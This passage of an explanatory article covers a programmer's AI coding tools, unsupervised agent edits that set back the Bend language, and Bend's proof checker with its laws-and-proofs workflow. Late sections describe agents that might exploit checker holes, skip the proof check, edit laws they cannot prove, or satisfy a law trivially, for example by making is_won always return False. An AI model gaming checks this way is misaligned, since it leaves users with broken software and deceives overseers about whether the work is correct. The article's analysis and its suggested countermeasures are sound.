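In the same post, Taelin worried about inequality. If a model can do in two hours what an expert failed to do in months, access to the best models becomes a large advantage. The LamBench scores partly support this concern, since DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about half as many problems as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NitpickLawyer, who regularly uses models on a personal computer, said many cheap rivals to Opus went "haywire" on their first real task.

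Other programmers in that discussion thought the gap mattered less. cmrdporcupine conceded that engineers without the best models might be at a competitive disadvantage, but was content with models that could write competent code for a tenth of the price, and thought better code review tools now mattered more than better models. adrian_b compared the situation to the move from shared mainframes to personal computers, which were slower but let adrian_b get more done because nobody else controlled or rationed their use. adrian_b expected the same of open-weight models. That may well hold for everyday programming, but it is less reassuring for work like HVM5, where a cheap model might never find the improvement, however many times its owner ran it.

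## The case that models still need close human checking

Taelin announced Fable's changes to HVM5 before he had audited them. Audits matter even more for Bend, because one mistake in its proof checker can make every proof worthless. In the month after the HVM5 post, Taelin wrote that coding agents had set Bend back and that its checker had accepted a proof of a false statement.

### From helper scripts to agents

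Taelin thought in 2024 that GPTs couldn't reason, but he was already using language models for his own work before he bet against them. In May 2023, 11 months before the A::B challenge, he created ChatSH, a program for talking to GPT in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands). The model could also run commands on his computer, and Taelin (2023), in *ChatSH*, joked "What could go wrong?" He explained that he was sharing the tool because he found it extremely useful.

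His later tools leave more of the work to the model. *Taelin AI Scripts* lists six of them. With `holefill`, he types `.?.` where code is missing and a model fills the gap, so he has only a little new code to read each time. `shot` edits code from a single request, and `refactor` reorganises existing code. `board` has a panel of AI advisers review a file. `long` gives Codex a goal, then alternates between Codex working on it and the panel reviewing the work. Nobody has to read the code at any point. The panel may catch many mistakes, but its members are also language models and may miss the same things as the model that wrote the code.

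### Giving up AI coding, then taking it back

On 21 June 2026, Taelin took back a post, since deleted, in which he had given up coding with AI. He had let Codex edit Bend unsupervised, and its edits had delayed the project. He now thought that using AI carefully was better than coding by hand, which was still better than using AI carelessly.

Taelin didn't have Fable at the time. US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it on 12 June, three days after his HVM5 post, and Anthropic didn't restore it until 1 July. A stronger model than the one he used in Codex might have caused less trouble, but it wouldn't necessarily have made unsupervised work safe. Even rare errors add up over many edits, as they do on long A::B rows, and a programmer who trusts a better model may let it run longer.

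A wrong step in A::B spoils only one answer, but later edits to a program build on earlier ones, so a programmer who finds a faulty edit may have to redo every edit that followed it.

Taelin still endorsed three uses of AI: audits, well-specified refactors and sanity checks. In an audit, the model looks for faults in existing code, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. A refactor changes how code is organised but not what it does, so the programmer can compare the new version with the old one. A sanity check quickly tests whether an idea or result is plausible. In each case, Taelin decides what the program should do and can judge the model's answer faster than he could have produced it. Fable's discovery of the bit with two meanings in HVM5 is a good example.

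This is one programmer's judgement of one project, and mistakes matter unusually much in Bend. Careless use of AI may well be good enough for something like the web app GPT-5.1 wrote for Taelin, where the user can see most of what goes wrong. But a faulty proof checker may look normal until somebody uses it to prove something false.

### How an endless loop proves a falsehood

Bend's type checker is also its proof checker, as in Lean and Rocq, two established proof languages. A type describes the kind of value a program produces, such as a number or a list. In these languages, a statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. To prove "if P, then Q", for example, a programmer writes a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

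A false statement corresponds to a type that has no values, usually called Empty. A proof language is consistent if nobody can write a program of type Empty that the checker accepts. A single exception is enough to ruin the language, because a proof of Empty can be turned into a proof of anything. This is the simplest way to get one, in simplified notation:

```
oops : Empty
oops = oops
```

The checker has to determine whether the right-hand side has type Empty. That side is just `oops`, which the first line declares to have type Empty, so the types match. Running the program would never produce a value, because `oops` would call itself forever. But people normally check proofs without running them, so a checker that looked only at the types would accept this circular one.

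On 4 July 2026, Taelin argued that Bend could prevent this with two restrictions. The first lets a function call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. A function that adds up the list [a, b, c] can call itself on [b, c], then on [c], then on the empty list, where it has to stop. `oops` has no input that could shrink, so the checker rejects it. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms preserves an earlier description of the language that advertised both "unrestricted recursion" and a proof assistant. A consistent language can offer both only if it keeps the unrestricted functions out of its proofs.

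The first restriction isn't enough, because a program can also loop without any function calling itself by name. The standard example is:

```
(λf. f f) (λf. f f)
```

The function on the left takes an input f and applies it to itself. Its input here is the function on the right, which is identical. To run the program, the computer replaces each f in `f f` with that input, which gives `(λf. f f) (λf. f f)` again. Every later step does the same, so the program never finishes.

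The loop works because f occurs twice in `f f`, so each step uses up one function but copies the other. Taelin's second restriction forbids copying functions. In pure lambda calculus, if no variable may occur more than once, each step removes a λ and a function call and puts the input in at most one place. The program therefore gets smaller with every step, so a program with 100 parts can't run for more than 100 steps.

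Ordinary types also prevent `f f`, because f would have to be a function that accepts its own type as input. But a programmer may be able to get round this by defining a type that contains functions on itself:

```
Wrap = wrap (Wrap → Empty)

bad  : Wrap → Empty
bad  = λw. (unwrap w) w

bad (wrap bad) : Empty
```

`bad` takes a wrapped function, unwraps it, and applies it to the wrapped original. Applying `bad` to a wrapped copy of itself produces the same endless loop as before, now with the type `Empty`. Lean and Rocq reject the definition of `Wrap`, so they can let programmers copy functions freely. Taelin's restriction makes `bad` itself illegal, because it uses `w` twice and `w` contains a function. The ban on copying therefore has to cover data that contains functions as well as functions themselves. Copying a list of numbers doesn't create this problem, because a program can't apply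 a number to anything.

The ban makes some ordinary programs harder to write. The obvious version of map, for instance, needs a copy of its function for each element of the list. A language that forbids this needs a safe alternative, and any alternative might introduce a loop.

The two restrictions also depend on each other. A program can mention a named function in many places, and each mention in effect inserts another copy of its code. The simple argument about shrinking programs doesn't cover this, so the restriction on recursion has to. A full proof of consistency would have to show that named functions, copied data and Bend's types can't combine to produce a loop. Bend's website links to a paper on the core theory, BendTT, but not to an outside audit or a computer-checked proof that the language is consistent. Taelin's argument is a good reason to expect the design to be consistent,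 but it doesn't prove that it is.

### The hole that Fable found

Even a perfect proof about Bend's design wouldn't guarantee that the software follows the design. Fable found that Bend's implementation broke Taelin's rule, and it used the mistake to prove a false statement. It also proposed fixes, but Taelin rejected them and devised his own.

Fable's proof was unusually strong evidence of a fault, because Taelin could see whether Bend's checker accepted it without having to trust Fable's reasoning. A fix is much harder to judge. It has to block every proof that exploits the mistake, including those nobody has thought of, and still allow the programs people want to write. For example, a checker might forbid copying functions but overlook a function inside a list. A fix that handled only lists would stop one false proof, but functions inside every other kind of data could still be copied.

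This fits Taelin's list of endorsed uses, since the model audited the checker and he decided how to change it. It is weaker evidence that models can't design such a fix. Taelin judged Fable's proposals himself, and nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of them with his fix, which could also turn out to have a hole.

Rocq is decades old, and its developers keep a public list of past bugs that allowed users to prove falsehoods. A bug of this kind therefore doesn't show that Bend is unusually badly made. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observed that people with enough confidence in proof-checking software had been happily letting language models write proofs. He gave the example of HOL Light, which has survived particularly intense audits. But Bend has received far less scrutiny than checkers like HOL Light and has yet to earn that confidence.

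The checker's correctness also matters more when a model writes the proofs. A human mathematician who found a way to prove falsehoods would probably report it, but a coding agent that has to keep trying until the checker accepts its work may find it and use it.

### Laws for the human, proofs for the AI

By September 2026, Taelin had released a version of Bend designed for this division of labour. A file called `LAWS.bend` contains laws, which are precise statements about what the program must always do. An AI writes the program and, in `PROOF.bend`, proofs that the program obeys the laws. If a change breaks a law, the old proof no longer works, and the checker rejects the change until the AI finds a version it can prove correct. Bend's developers expect that people will eventually stop reading and writing code but will still need an unambiguous way to tell AIs what they want.

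This only works if models can write the proofs. Writing them used to be the main obstacle to formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that software meets its requirements. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification has historically taken experts years of effort. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem, and Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Bend is a newer language with fewer examples for models to learn from, but its developers at least have good reason to expect that AIs can do this kind of work.

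The checker's speed matters too, since an agent may need many attempts. Bend's developers say its checker takes a second at most, while Lean and Rocq can take minutes on a medium-sized project. An agent can therefore check its work after every change. Without those checks, it can build on a mistake for hours, which is how unsupervised edits can do so much damage.

The website demonstrates the system with a game that the player must never be able to win. Without its comments, the law is:

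```
law you_cant_win:
  for moves: List<Move>
  board = replay(start(), moves)
  is_won(board) == False{}
```

It covers every possible list of moves. `replay` carries out the moves from the starting board, `is_won` checks whether the player has won on the resulting board, and the answer must always be False. Testing can cover only some of these lists. If the player has four possible moves at each turn, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves.

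In the demonstration, the user asks Claude to make the board wrap around, so that a player who leaves one side comes back on the other. Without the law, Claude's change makes the game winnable and goes live. The checker blocks that change when the law is in place, and Claude has to keep trying until it builds a wall and proves that winning is still impossible.

A game with a single row is enough to show how such a proof can work. P is the player, G the goal and # a wall:

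```
original:         P . . # . G
with edge wall:   # P . . # . G
```

In the original game, the proof needs three facts: the player starts to the left of the wall, no move from there crosses the wall, and the goal is on the other side. The proof goes through the list of moves one at a time, so it is a recursive function whose input gets shorter with every call, which is the kind of recursion Taelin's first restriction allows. Once the board wraps around, a player at the left edge can step left and land on the goal. This makes the second fact false, so the proof fails. A new wall at the left edge makes that fact true again, and the AI can repair the proof.

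The game also shows why consistency matters in practice. If Bend allowed unrestricted recursion in proofs, the AI could leave the game winnable and still "prove" `you_cant_win` by having the proof call itself on the same list of moves. The checker would accept this proof for the same reason it would accept `oops`.

### What the laws leave out

The developers write on the website that with laws in place, "Merging a bug is mathematically impossible". At the bottom of the same page, they warn users to expect bugs in Bend. Even if Bend had no bugs, the laws would rule out only bugs that break them. Someone who asks for a board that wraps around presumably wants the wrapping to work, but the law `you_cant_win` doesn't require that. The AI could satisfy it by ignoring the request, or by making a game in which the player can't move at all.

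Independent writers on related projects have made the same point about formal verification and about instructions in general. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that a proof covers the specification and model behind it but doesn't show that the requirements capture everything users need. &Truth, a start-up, plans to check code in many programming languages with tools built on Lean. Unlike Bend's users, its customers wouldn't have to adopt a new language or trust a new checker, but they would still have to write down what they want.

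*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) argues that people can never completely specify what they want. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't need to add that the friend shouldn't bring raw beans or take a cup from a stranger, and nobody could list every such condition. As Bend's developers claim, laws are more precise than ordinary language, but each law covers only one part of a request. Users can still write laws to protect what matters most to them. For example, a shop could have a law that no sequence of orders ever makes its stock negative, and leave the colour of the buttons to the AI.

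Writing even one law correctly can be difficult. A law requiring a sorting function to return a sorted list also permits a function that always returns an empty list. The programmer needs a second law requiring the output to contain exactly the same elements as the input. In the game, the AI could make `is_won` always return False, and `you_cant_win` would then be true and easy to prove even with the player standing on the goal. Another law could prevent this by requiring `is_won` to return True whenever the player reaches the goal.

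The recommended setup also relies on the agent in ways that the demonstration doesn't show. Users add a few lines to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents, telling the agent to run `bend PROOF.bend` before it commits a change. An agent could skip this check, or edit the laws when it can't prove them. Teams can prevent the first problem by having their server run the check and reject any change that fails, and the second by requiring a person to approve every change to `LAWS.bend`.

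The developers also suggest asking the agent to write laws for whatever should never break. Somebody still has to read those laws, because the checker can't verify that they express what the user meant. `you_cant_win` is four lines long, so it takes much less time to read than the game, but a careful reader would also have to look at `start`, `replay` and `is_won`.
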